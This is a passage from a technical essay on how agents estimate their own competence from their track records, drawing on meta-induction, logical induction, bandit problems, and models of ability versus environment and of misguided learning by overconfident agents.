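The fourth step relies on experience, but the third has already given the agent a reason to rely on track records. Hans Reichenbach had earlier made a similar argument, that induction will succeed if any method can. But a clairvoyant might succeed in a world too irregular for ordinary induction. A meta-inductive agent in that world would see the clairvoyant's record and start to follow her.

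The argument applies to self-confidence with little change. An agent that knows nothing about the sources of its judgement can still have a reason to rely on it if that judgement has done better than the alternatives. The agent loses this reason if the alternatives overtake its own judgement.

The main objection comes from David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible sequence of successes and failures is equally likely, the next outcome is a coin toss whatever the record so far, and every method has the same expected number of errors, even one that bets against whatever has worked. It is then hard to see how meta-induction could be better than any other method.

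In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2017), Schurz replied that the two results don't conflict. Wolpert's theorem is about an average over all sequences, while the regret bound holds for each sequence separately. Most sequences contain no useful pattern, and in those meta-induction loses slightly by following methods that were merely lucky. In the few that do contain one, it gains a lot. When all sequences are equally likely, the small losses and large gains cancel exactly.

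But treating all sequences as equally likely is a strong assumption. Over a long series, it makes the agent almost certain that about half the outcomes will be successes and that no method will beat chance. Someone who wonders whether experience is worth learning from has no reason to be certain of that. So the reply seems to successfully defend meta-induction as the best policy available. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will do well, and Schurz doesn't claim otherwise.

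### Traders with budgets

The bound applies to a finite list of methods. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) tests a reasoner's beliefs against every efficient betting strategy at once. It deals with uncertainty about mathematics, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which longer thought would settle without any new observation. Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

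Their work matters for self-assessment because a program's output is also a mathematical fact. If a program has access to its own code and input but is uncertain whether it will solve a problem correctly, it is uncertain about the result of a calculation it hasn't finished.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its stated probability. Each day, programs called traders place orders based on the prices, while a separate process slowly produces proofs. If the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader that buys one share a day will make 50 cents a day once the proof arrives.

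A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. "Efficient" means that the time a trader takes to compute its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some power of *n*.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm does three things:

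1. It admits one more trader from a list that includes every efficient one.
2. It holds each trader to a budget by scaling down any order that could lose more than the trader has left. A trader that could already have lost everything can place no more orders, and one that has made money can place bigger ones.
3. It adds up all the orders, counting traders further down the list for less, and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

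The allowed gain halves each day, so the traders together can never make more than $1. Orders must also change smoothly with the price. Otherwise a trader could buy a claim below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, and there might be no price at which it would stop trading. A trader's money acts like a weight in exponential weights, because a trader that has been right has more to bet with. The algorithm has to set prices that leave that trader nothing to gain.

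### Calibration and trust in later beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a calibration theorem from the fact that no trader can exploit the reasoner. The theorem applies to any efficiently generated series of claims that proofs will eventually settle. If the reasoner gives probabilities of about 80% to infinitely many of these claims, and the share of those claims that are true approaches a limit, then that limit is about 80%.

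The condition about a limit matters. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each batch are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that the reasoner can't predict. The reasoner is right to give each claim a probability of 50%, but each batch outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so its calibration looks very poor on most days. The theorem guarantees only that the share of true claims comes close to 50% again and again. The five failures that share a faulty tool pose the same problem on a small scale.

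Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose 80% claims come true too rarely can raise the average by also assigning 80% to claims it is certain are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. If the reasoner learns how its earlier predictions turned out before making the next one, its average error shrinks to zero, even on subsets of claims that an efficient program picks to expose a bias.

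Their self-trust theorem concerns the reasoner's later beliefs. Roughly, for any claim φ and probability *p*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of a claim, on that supposition it is at least about 95% sure now, even if it otherwise finds the claim unlikely. A related result is that its present probability for a claim matches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so it can't give a claim 70% while expecting more thought to lower that to 50%.

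There is an exception for claims about the later belief itself. Consider the claim "tomorrow I will give this claim a probability below 50%". If the reasoner learns that it will give 50% or more, it knows that the claim is false, so it shouldn't defer to its later self. The exact theorem allows for this by blurring the threshold slightly. (It also deals only in probabilities. An agent that wants to *prove* its later reasoning sound meets an obstacle from Löb's theorem.)

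This is a narrower kind of self-trust than a person usually needs, because the later reasoner is the same algorithm with more time and more proofs. A pilot climbing into thin air can't count on reasoning as well at 10,500 feet as she does now, so the theorem gives her no reason to defer to the beliefs she will have there. Nor does it help predict whether Professor Procrastinate will write her review, since it covers the reasoner's future beliefs, not its actions.

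### What "in the limit" leaves out

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. An algorithm could give absurd probabilities for its first thousand days and still be a logical inductor, because changing its probabilities on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a trader can exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable claim, a day after which the reasoner will stay nearly sure of it. If such a program existed, anyone could find out whether a claim is provable by waiting until that day and checking the reasoner's probability. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no general procedure can determine whether a claim is provable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

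Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. If an agent has made fifteen attempts, the theorems about logical induction guarantee nothing about the sixteenth. The regret bound does give a numerical guarantee at that point, though a weak one.

### Promises and delivery

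A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that make a series of choices and receive a reward between 0 and 1 for each. A hypothesis in this theory consists of a recommended option and a promised reward, such as "Go by your own judgement, which will earn 0.9 on this task." The agent also states its own estimate of the reward each time it chooses.

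They call an agent rational if its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run and it doesn't ignore attractive offers without a reason. If a hypothesis keeps promising higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards on those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

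Suppose an agent's own judgement predicts an average reward of 0.9 per task, where each success earns 1, but succeeds in only 4 of 10 tests. It predicted a total of 9 and earned 4, so its record is −5. The default rule predicts 0.7 per task and succeeds in 7 of 10 tests, so its record is 0. The agent has good reason to reject the first prediction but no reason to reject the second. If its own judgement had predicted only 0.4, that record would also be 0 despite the same number of failures, because the record penalises overestimating the reward rather than failure itself. The agent still wouldn't need to follow its own judgement, because the default rule predicts a higher reward and earns it.

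Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Before each choice, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit. A discredited hypothesis can therefore always build up enough wealth to be tested again, though the waits may get longer and longer.

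This matters for an agent that has lost faith in its own judgement after a bad run. If its judgement has improved, later tests will show it.

The theory describes long-run behaviour, but the auction also gives a bound for shorter series, because the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance given to the hypotheses. In one proposed scheme, the hypothesis in place *i* on the list gets 1/(*n*·*i*²) in round *n*. The agent's estimates then exceed its rewards by an average of at most 0.36 a round over 15 rounds, and at most 0.012 over a thousand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 15-round bound is too large to be of much use.

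Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent covering every hypothesis computable within a certain time can't generally run within that time itself. If it could, some hypothesis could copy the agent's calculation, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and predict the full reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis. An agent that judges all methods of a given complexity therefore needs more computing power than the methods do.

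### Methods the agent never tried

Regret measures the agent's performance only against the methods in its pool. The agent in the worked example learns to prefer a rule that errs three times in ten, and it would do so even if a method outside its pool never erred. If every method in the pool errs nine times in ten, the agent can have almost no regret and still err about nine times in ten.

The bound also assumes that the agent learns how every method would have done, but often it learns only about the one it followed. The failing agent has fifteen results from its own method and none from any other, so it can't tell whether another method would have done better.

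One remedy is to correct for how rarely the agent picks each method. If it follows its own judgement one time in five, it counts each loss from that judgement five times. This makes the totals right on average, but the record noisier. A standard version of this approach has a bound of √(2*TN* ln *N*). With two methods (*N* = 2) and a thousand rounds (*T* = 1000), this comes to 53 errors instead of 19.

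This problem is often easier to fix for judgements. The doctor can write down her own diagnosis before she looks at the checklist, then score both hers and the checklist's when the test results come back, whichever she acted on. She can't do the same for a surgical skill, because an operation she didn't perform has no outcome.

### When the world reacts to the choice

Recorded losses can mislead when the choice of method affects the tasks. Suppose a teacher gives a student harder problems when she works unaided and easier ones when she follows the textbook method. If she works unaided and scores both methods on the problems she gets, the textbook method may look poor. If she had followed it all along, she would have had easier problems and perhaps made fewer errors. Her regret correctly compares the methods on the problems she had, but it doesn't measure what she would have gained by switching.

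Oesterheld and colleagues give an extreme case, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes A could apparently have had 1, and one that takes B gets 0 when it could have had 0.5, so the agent has a regret of 0.5 every time unless it can randomize in a way the environment can't predict. But following the hypothesis "take A and get 0.5" always yields the predicted reward, so an agent that judges hypotheses by the rewards they yield learns to take A almost every time, without needing to know what B would have given.

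Randomizing reduces the regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that rationality should require it, partly because low regret can mean low reward. They describe a problem where the first option gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2 and the second gives *p*/4 more, where *p* is the probability that the agent takes the first. An agent certain to take the first option gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since the second would have given 1. An agent certain to take the second has no regret but gets only 0.25, a third as much.

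## The agent's ability or its circumstances

An agent that counts its results, or weights its methods by their errors, can forecast its next attempt without asking why earlier attempts failed. One objection is that a rational agent doesn't need even this much self-examination, because if it knew enough about the world, it would already know how likely it was to succeed and wouldn't need a separate opinion of itself.

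### Self-confidence as a belief about the world

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, use the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Sensors along the roads give the truck's software some idea of where the gang is. Suppose the software has a list of hypotheses about the gang that includes the true one, and can work out exactly what each of them implies for every possible plan. Its chance of making the delivery is then

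$$\max_{\text{plan}}\ \sum_h P(h\mid\text{record})\;P(\text{success}\mid h,\text{plan})$$

For each plan, the software averages the chance of success over the hypotheses *h*, giving more weight to the probable ones. It then picks the plan with the highest average. The argument that it needs no further opinion of itself goes as follows:

1. Past deliveries bear on this number only by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses.
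2. Bayes' rule already makes exactly the right change to those probabilities.
3. The truck will follow the best plan, because it makes no errors in finding it.
4. Its self-confidence should therefore equal this number, and its record gives it no further reason to raise or lower it.

If the truck loses its doughnuts three times in a row, it may become much less confident in itself, but only because it now thinks the gang is faster or cleverer than it had supposed. AIXI, the idealized agent that weighs all computable environments, works the same way. Demski and Garrabrant's formula for it has terms for actions, observations, rewards and possible environments, but none for the agent's own skill.

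An agent's forecast is the same whether it counts a physical weakness as part of itself or as part of its circumstances. Israelsen and colleagues define the agent as the algorithms, models and data, and count the hardware as part of its context, along with the roads and the weather. On that definition, software that discovers worn brakes has learned something about its environment. A person would be more likely to count a weak knee as part of herself.

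Israelsen and colleagues score an agent on five things: how favourable the expected outcomes are, how good its planner is, how well its model fits reality, how well it understood its user, and its past record. They note that the scores for the model and the user become irrelevant if the model and the goals are perfect. If the planner were also perfect, its score would be irrelevant too. The past record would add nothing because the model would already reflect it, so only the expected outcome would be left, which is the number in the formula.

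The argument seems valid, but it requires unlimited computing power and a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and no embedded agent has either.

### Hypotheses the agent doesn't have

The first requirement is realizability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayesian updating keeps one guarantee even when this requirement fails. If a hypothesis starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000, the probability the agent assigns to its whole record is always at least a thousandth of the record's probability under that hypothesis. As with exponential weights, the agent's predictions over a long record therefore can't be much worse than those of the best hypothesis on its list.

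They also note that, despite this guarantee, the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may be wrong about hidden variables and causes. The last two errors are a problem for self-assessment, because the agent's ability is a hidden variable and assigning blame for a failure requires knowing what caused it.

The guarantee is also worth little if every hypothesis on the list is bad, just as low regret is worth little if every method is bad. Suppose the truck considers only two hypotheses, that the gang is based in the north or in the south. On either hypothesis, a cautious route past the sensors succeeds 80% of the time. Neither hypothesis allows for rain, which blinds the sensors. The truck takes the cautious route ten times and delivers three times. Because both hypotheses predict the same success rate, these results don't change the truck's credence in either. It will still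 forecast an 80% chance of success for the eleventh delivery and, if nothing else changes, for every later one.

A simple count starting from Beta(1,1) gives 4/12, or 33%. The count doesn't include rain, but it responds to an error that no hypothesis on the list describes. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that an agent could look for such errors by testing its model against its logs. If the truck's chance of making each delivery were 80%, the probability of three or fewer successes in ten would be less than one in a thousand. The test needs logs, so the truck can't run it before its first delivery on a new road network.

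A defender of the original argument can reply that the truck should add another hypothesis: "Something I haven't thought of gives me an unknown success rate." *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes an agent that compares its current model with a rival by dividing the record's probability under the rival by its probability under the current model. The agent switches to the rival if the ratio is high enough. The truck's record is about 116 times as probable under a rival that spreads its credence evenly over all success rates as it is under the truck's current model. Even if the truck had started with only 5% credence in the rival, it would now have 86%.

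*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) takes a related approach. Its decision makers have reasons for a set of models but fear that none is correct, so they also consider "unstructured" models, for which they have no such reasons.

The truck is still Bayesian under this reply. But the hypothesis the reply adds is only a success rate, with no description of the world, so it amounts to an estimate of competence.

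The agent's own choices also limit what it can learn. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI agent whose hypotheses don't include the true one, so it settles on whichever of them best fit the data its actions produce. A truck that only takes the cautious route will end up with a model fitted to that route.

### Consequences the agent can't work out

The argument also assumed that the agent knows everything that follows from its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact state of its world, but can work out only roughly what will happen. Such an agent can make bad plans even though its hypothesis is right. It also can't tell how much an observation supports a hypothesis if it doesn't know what the hypothesis predicted.

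A chess player is in a similar situation. She knows every rule, so she has nothing left to observe about the game itself, and in principle she could calculate the best move in any position. In practice, her past results predict how well she will play much better than anything she could deduce from the rules.

Israelsen and colleagues show the same thing with the truck's planner, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead. On a simulated map with 13 junctions, looking six to ten moves ahead worked about equally well. On a map with 45 junctions, looking 22 or 28 moves ahead worked about as well as the reference planner's 25, but looking seven or ten moves ahead worked far worse. A truck that looked seven or ten moves ahead and did well on the small map would be wrong to expect the same on the large one, even with a perfect model of both.

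On the large map, a planner that looked only one move ahead came fairly close to the reference planner's performance. Israelsen and colleagues think that planners that looked slightly further ahead predicted the gang's approach, hesitated, and incurred penalties for loitering. This result would be hard to predict without testing, which is a good reason to record how each planner performs on each kind of map.

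### Dividing the blame for three failures

Most agents are unsure of both their ability and their environment. In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) study an agent that is more likely to succeed when its ability is higher or its environment is better, but that sees only whether it succeeds. Ability here means whatever the agent takes from one environment to another, so its competence depends on both its ability and its environment.

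Suppose an agent's ability is either high or low and its environment is either friendly or hostile. The agent gives high ability and a friendly environment a 50% chance each, treats the two as independent, and then fails three times.

| Ability | Environment | Chance of success | Probability of three failures | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Friendly | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
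| High | Hostile | 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.25 | 0.242 |
| Low | Friendly | 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.25 | 0.242 |
| Low | Hostile | 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.25 | 0.515 |

The agent's credence in high ability falls from 0.5 to 0.24, and its credence in a hostile environment rises to 0.76. Its forecast for the next attempt falls from 40% to 20%. It should blame both itself and its environment, equally in this example.

After the three failures, the agent's beliefs about its ability and its environment are no longer independent. If the agent learns that the environment is hostile, its credence in high ability rises from 0.24 to 0.32. If it learns that the environment is friendly, that credence drops to 0.003, because a high-ability agent in a friendly environment would almost never fail three times running. Statisticians call this explaining away: evidence for one cause of a failure makes the other less likely.

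Learning that the environment is hostile raises the agent's credence in its own high ability only to 0.32, which is still below the initial 0.5. Its failures remain some evidence of low ability because, even in a hostile environment, a high-ability agent succeeds three times as often as a low-ability one.

Now suppose the agent started with 90% credence in high ability. The same three failures lower that credence only to 74% and raise its credence in a hostile environment to 92%. It gives its next attempt a 27% chance of success, close to the less confident agent's 20%. But in a new environment, equally likely to be friendly or hostile, it would forecast 50%, and the less confident agent 30%. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq give the example of someone who fails to quit smoking, blames a stressful period at work, and still expects quitting to be easy once work calms down.

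The confident agent applied Bayes' rule correctly, though an observer might accuse it of making excuses. Any mistake is in its prior. Psychologists have measured biases in how people assign credit and blame, and Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model shows that such a pattern can arise without a wish to protect one's self-image.

Whether a confident agent blames its circumstances for a failure can depend on what the task requires. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq imagine a manager working with an employee who is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. If a project needs two skilled people, a manager who is sure of his own skill will conclude from a failure that the employee is unskilled. If one skilled person is enough, he will put the failure down to bad luck and learn almost nothing about the employee. A manager who is sure he is unskilled will learn almost nothing about the employee from a failure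 in the first case, but will conclude in the second that the employee is unskilled.

Self-confidence can even make an agent more pessimistic about its current project. Suppose a skilled manager and a skilled employee almost always succeed, an unskilled manager with a skilled employee succeeds two times in three, and any manager with an unskilled employee succeeds one time in three. After one failure, the confident manager is nearly certain that the employee is unskilled, so he puts the chance of success at 33%. A manager who thinks he is unskilled isn't sure whether the employee is skilled, so he puts it at 44%.

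### Two explanations that predict the same record

Suppose the agent in the two-by-two example stays in the same environment and its success rate settles at 30%. It can soon rule out the cases with a 90% or 10% chance of success. The remaining two are "high ability, hostile environment" and "low ability, friendly environment". Both give any record of *k* successes in *n* attempts the probability

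$$0.3^k\times0.7^{n-k}$$

so no record from this environment, however long, can change the odds between them.

The agent that started at 50% credence in high ability, and fell to 24% after three failures, goes back to 50%. The confident agent goes back to 90%. Both correctly give the next attempt a 30% chance of success, but they will never agree on whether ability or circumstances explain it.

Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove a more general version of this result. In a stable environment, a more confident agent and a less confident one eventually make the same correct forecast, but the more confident one still thinks better of itself and worse of the environment. Realizability doesn't prevent this, since both agents' hypotheses included the truth from the start. The agents learn to predict correctly without learning which state is true, a distinction made in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified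 Models* (2025).

An agent that will never leave its environment can forecast its success without knowing whether its ability or its circumstances explain its record. It could replace the four cases with three success rates, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and forecast just as well. The distinction matters when the agent moves to a new environment. If that environment is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, a high-ability agent succeeds 60% of the time on average and a low-ability agent 20%. The two agents with identical records would therefore forecast success rates of 56% and 40%. The distinction also matters to an agent deciding whether to practise or to look for an easier setting.

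The two middle cases may rarely have exactly the same success rate. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq acknowledge that if the rates differ at all, the agent eventually learns the truth about its ability, but this may take a long time. If the success rates were 30% and 35%, the agent would typically need about 530 attempts to reach odds of 20 to 1. Exact ties are also possible again if ability and environment can take many values. For example, if the chance of success is an ability score multiplied by an environment score, 30% could be 0.6 × 0.5 or 0.5 × 0.6.

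### Breaking the tie

The most direct way to tell ability from circumstances is to try a second environment. If an agent considers the two explanations equally likely and doesn't know whether the new environment is favorable, one success there raises its credence in high ability from 50% to 75%, and one failure lowers it to 33%.

Varying the environment also helps from the start. Three failures in one environment left the first agent with 24% credence in high ability. Three failures in three separately drawn environments would have left it with 11%, and would have taken the confident agent from 90% to 53%. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that if the environment keeps changing at random, any agent that hasn't ruled out the truth will eventually learn its ability. They expect job rotation to make workers more realistic about themselves, because blaming twenty hostile employers in a row is much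 less plausible than blaming one.

However, the agent has to know roughly how common friendly environments are. If it thinks they might all be hostile, it again can't tell whether its results reflect its ability or its circumstances, even across many environments. Someone who succeeds 30% of the time everywhere could be an able person in a hostile world or a less able one in a friendly world.

Other agents' results can help if the agent can't change environments. Suppose that after its three failures, the first agent sees a peer succeed once in the same environment, and the peer is equally likely to have high or low ability. The agent's credence that the environment is hostile falls from 0.76 to 0.51, and its credence that it has high ability falls from 0.24 to 0.16. But its forecast for its next attempt rises from 20% to 23%, because the improved outlook for the environment outweighs the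 lower estimate of its ability.

Comparison with peers only partly solves the problem, because the agent is usually unsure of their ability too. A peer's success rate shows that the environment is friendly if it settles at 90%, and hostile if it settles at 10%. But if it settles at 30%, like the agent's own, it doesn't show whether ability or the environment explains the agent's results. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq add that an overconfident agent with many failures may dismiss its peers' successes as luck.

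The agent can also vary its effort, provided it knows how effort would affect each case. Suppose that working twice as hard would raise a low-ability agent's chance of success in a friendly environment from 30% to 60%, but would leave a high-ability agent's chance in a hostile environment at 30%, because the obstacle there is outside its control. If the agent then succeeds in six of ten attempts, the odds are about 7 to 1 that its ability is low and its environment friendly.

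An agent that dislikes bad news about itself can act so that a failure reveals less about its ability. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2016), in *It's not my fault! Ego, excuses and perseverance*, suggest that some students do this by working too little or choosing very hard courses.

Software has an advantage over people here because it can often repeat a task with one thing changed. A person who fails an exam can't retake it with a different examiner and no memory of the first attempt. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI customer-service agents, recommends replaying failed cases while separately varying the model, its instructions and its tools. If this doesn't isolate a cause, the system records several causes or marks the cause as unknown, because blaming the model by mistake might lead the system to train it to work around a broken tool.

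Replay can also show that failure has no single cause. In the two-by-two example, a low-ability agent in a hostile environment succeeds 10% of the time. Improving either its ability or its environment would raise this to 30%, and improving both would raise it to 90%.

### Counting the same failures twice

A separate estimate of competence is useful for errors that the agent's model of the world doesn't explain. The agent can look for these errors by comparing its results with the forecasts it made before each attempt. The truck forecast an 80% chance of delivery on each of ten attempts but delivered only three times, so it should lower its confidence even though it can't identify what is wrong with its model. The same goes for a chess player who keeps losing positions she had judged winning.

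In the two-by-two example, the first agent put its chances of success at 40%, 25% and 21% before its three attempts. By those forecasts, it had about a 35% chance of failing all three. The failures are therefore no sign that its model is wrong, and the agent has already used them in the model to lower its estimate of its ability.

If the agent lowers its estimate again because of the same three failures, it counts that evidence twice. Its credence in high ability would fall from 24% to 15% and its forecast from 20% to 16%, which would be the right figures after six failures.

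A scoring system can make the same mistake. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' scenarios, the truck's score for past experience falls because it has done badly on a road network before. That is reasonable because this truck records its deliveries but doesn't use them to update its model. If it did, the expected outcome would already reflect the bad deliveries, and lowering the overall score for the truck's history as well would penalise it twice.

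## When confidence decides what is attempted

In the examples so far, the agent kept making attempts regardless of how it judged its own ability. But self-confidence affects what an agent attempts and how hard it tries, and therefore what evidence it gets. An agent that underestimates itself enough to stop trying won't have the successes that would have corrected its estimate.

### Giving up after bad luck

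Suppose that an agent gains 1 point for each success, loses 0.5 points for each attempt whether or not it succeeds, and has a true competence of 0.7. It gains 0.2 points per attempt on average, so it would do best to keep trying forever. But it doesn't know its competence. It starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, updates it by counting successes and failures, and tries only while its estimate is at least 0.5.

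If the first attempt fails, which happens 30% of the time, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent never tries again. If the first attempt succeeds, the agent gives up later if its failures ever outnumber its successes. Call the probability of ever giving up *r*. After a first success, the agent must lose its lead of one and then fall one behind. Each of those steps has probability *r*, so

$$r = 0.3 + 0.7r^2$$

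The solutions are 1 and 3/7. An agent that succeeds more often than it fails has some chance of never falling behind, so the right solution is 3/7, or about 43%.

An agent that starts from Beta(4,1), with an estimate of 0.8, gives up only if its failures ever outnumber its successes by four, which has a probability of (3/7)⁴, or about 3%. If it starts from Beta(8,2), the same estimate held more firmly, the probability of giving up is about 0.3%. Lemoine (2016), in *The Process of Self-Discovery*, finds the same pattern in a model where agents choose how much effort to make. Agents who are more pessimistic about their ability, or less sure of it, are more likely to stop trying. He connects this with learned helplessness, which psychologists first saw in animals that had received shocks they couldn't control. These animals lost the motivation to escape later shocks, which other animals escaped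 easily.

An agent that gives up keeps its last estimate, which is between 1/3 and 1/2. If an agent carries on, its estimate approaches 0.7. Over many agents who all have a competence of 0.7 and start from Beta(1,1), the long-run average estimate is therefore only about 0.55. This is an example of the hot stove effect, in which further attempts correct overestimates, but underestimates prevent the attempts that would correct them. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains if a low estimate makes a learner choose an option less often without dropping it, and shows that most Bayesian learners in this position underestimate the option.

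The agent may be acting rationally. If agents' competences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, those that failed their first attempt would have an average competence of 1/3, as they estimate. A quarter of them would have a competence above 0.5 and would be wrong to stop, but no agent that failed could tell whether it was in that quarter without trying again.

### Paying for information

So far the agent has considered only the reward it expects from the next attempt. If it also values what it will learn from the attempt, it may keep trying even when it expects to fail.

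Suppose an agent has failed once, estimates its competence at 1/3, and expects to have 100 more chances. It could make ten attempts regardless of the results, then use the other 90 chances only if its estimate has risen to at least 0.5. By its own estimate, the first ten attempts will lose 1.67 on average. It needs at least six successes to continue, which it thinks is 23% likely. Averaged over all outcomes, including those where it stops, the later attempts add about 2.9. The plan therefore gains about 1.2 on average, but it would lose on average if fewer than 52 chances remained after the first ten. An agent with a true competence of 0.7 would get at least six successes 85% of the time.

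The agent never has to think better of itself to justify this plan. Its estimate stays at 1/3 until new results change it.

The Gittins index gives the exact rule for an agent that values later rewards less than earlier ones. It is the guaranteed payment per round that the agent would value as much as the chance to keep trying and stop at any time. The agent should try while the index is above the cost of an attempt. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some of John Gittins's values for an agent that values each round at 75% of the one before. The index is 0.62 at Beta(1,1) and 0.43 after one failure, so this agent would still give up after a single failure if an attempt costs 0.5.

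A more patient agent would hold out longer. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that if an agent is patient enough, its index is close to the highest value it still considers plausible. In effect, such an agent acts on a more optimistic estimate than the one it believes.

Valuing information doesn't remove the risk entirely. Brezzi and Lai proved in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000) that even an agent following the best possible policy may never learn which option is better. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that this is true only if the agent discounts the future. At some point, a discounting agent correctly judges that it would lose more reward by finding out than it would gain from knowing.

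Watching others doesn't necessarily help either. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies agents who take turns choosing between two options, each picking whichever looks better given the results of earlier agents. With some probability, all but a few of them choose the worse one. If everyone avoids the option that looks unpromising, nobody produces the results that would change the others' minds.

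### Misguided learning

An overconfident agent keeps trying, so its record might be expected to correct it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show how it can learn the wrong lesson instead. In their model, the result of attempt *t* is

$$q_t = Q(e_t, a, \varphi) + \varepsilon_t$$

where *e* is the agent's action, *a* its ability, φ a fixed fact about its environment, and ε chance. They call φ the fundamental. The agent's true ability is *A*, but it is certain that its ability is some higher number *ã*. It knows the function *Q*, uses Bayes' rule to learn about φ, and takes whichever action looks best for the current attempt. Higher ability and a better fundamental both improve the result, and a better fundamental calls for a higher action.

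Galindo (2023), in *Learning with Misspecified Models*, illustrates the model with a student who chooses how hard to study. Her payoff is (*a* + *e*)φ − *e*²/2, where *a* is her ability, *e* is her effort, φ is how well the grading rewards ability and effort, and *e*²/2 is the burden of the effort. Her best effort equals φ. Suppose φ is 4 and her ability is 1, but she is certain that her ability is 4. Suppose also that she starts with the right belief about φ and changes her effort only after enough exams for luck to average out.

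| Belief about φ, and effort | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| 2.15 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| 2 (limit) | 10 | 10 |

At first she expects 24 and gets 12. She won't question her ability, so she concludes that φ is 2.5, the value that would explain a payoff of 12. She therefore studies less, expecting her payoff to rise to 13.1. It falls to 10.9 instead, so she lowers her opinion of the grading again. She stops revising when she believes φ is 2, because she then gets exactly what she expects. Heidhues and colleagues call this a stable belief.

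If she had been unable to change her effort, her belief would have stopped at 2.5 and her payoff would have stayed at 12. Her learning was self-defeating in the sense that acting on it made both worse.

### When the spiral occurs

Heidhues and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs reach the stable belief with probability one if:

1. There is only one stable belief.
2. The best action rises with the fundamental and doesn't rise with ability.
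3. The effects of the action, ability and the fundamental on the result are limited in size, and a better fundamental always makes at least some minimum difference.
4. The agent chooses the best action for the current attempt, without considering what it might learn.

The proof also requires the chance element to be independent from one attempt to the next, with a distribution that meets some technical conditions. The proof doesn't need the fourth condition if the result is linear in the fundamental and some further technical limits hold. It then covers the student's case, with suitable bounds on effort, ability and φ.

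The second condition is also sufficient for learning to be self-defeating if the agent starts near or above the best action. Delegation meets this condition, because a manager should delegate less if he is able and more if his colleague is able. An overconfident manager disappointed by the team's results blames his colleague and takes over more of the work. The results get worse, and he blames his colleague again. Learning can still be self-defeating when the best action rises with ability, as long as the best action depends much more on the fundamental.

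The spiral does no lasting harm if only some combination of ability and the fundamental matters, rather than each separately. Suppose the manager chooses only his own effort, and the result depends on that effort and the team's total ability. He overrates himself, and because the record can't separate his ability from his colleague's, he underrates his colleague by the same amount. He therefore gets the total right and chooses the best effort.

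The student is unlikely to discover her mistake. Once her belief has settled, her results vary around her forecast just as she expects them to by chance. The true explanation, an ability of 1 and a φ of 4, also predicts a payoff of 10 at her current effort, so further exams at that effort can't favour either explanation. To tell them apart, she would have to vary her effort. At an effort of 4, she would expect a payoff of 8 but get 12. If her ability were 4, no value of φ could explain both that result and her usual one.

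The overconfident student may instead give up. If a student could earn 11 by doing something else, one with an accurate view of her ability would stay and earn 12. The overconfident student would start out expecting 24 but leave once her forecast fell to 10.9. Heidhues and colleagues add that overconfident people may move from one task to another, blaming each in turn, and so learn little about their own ability.

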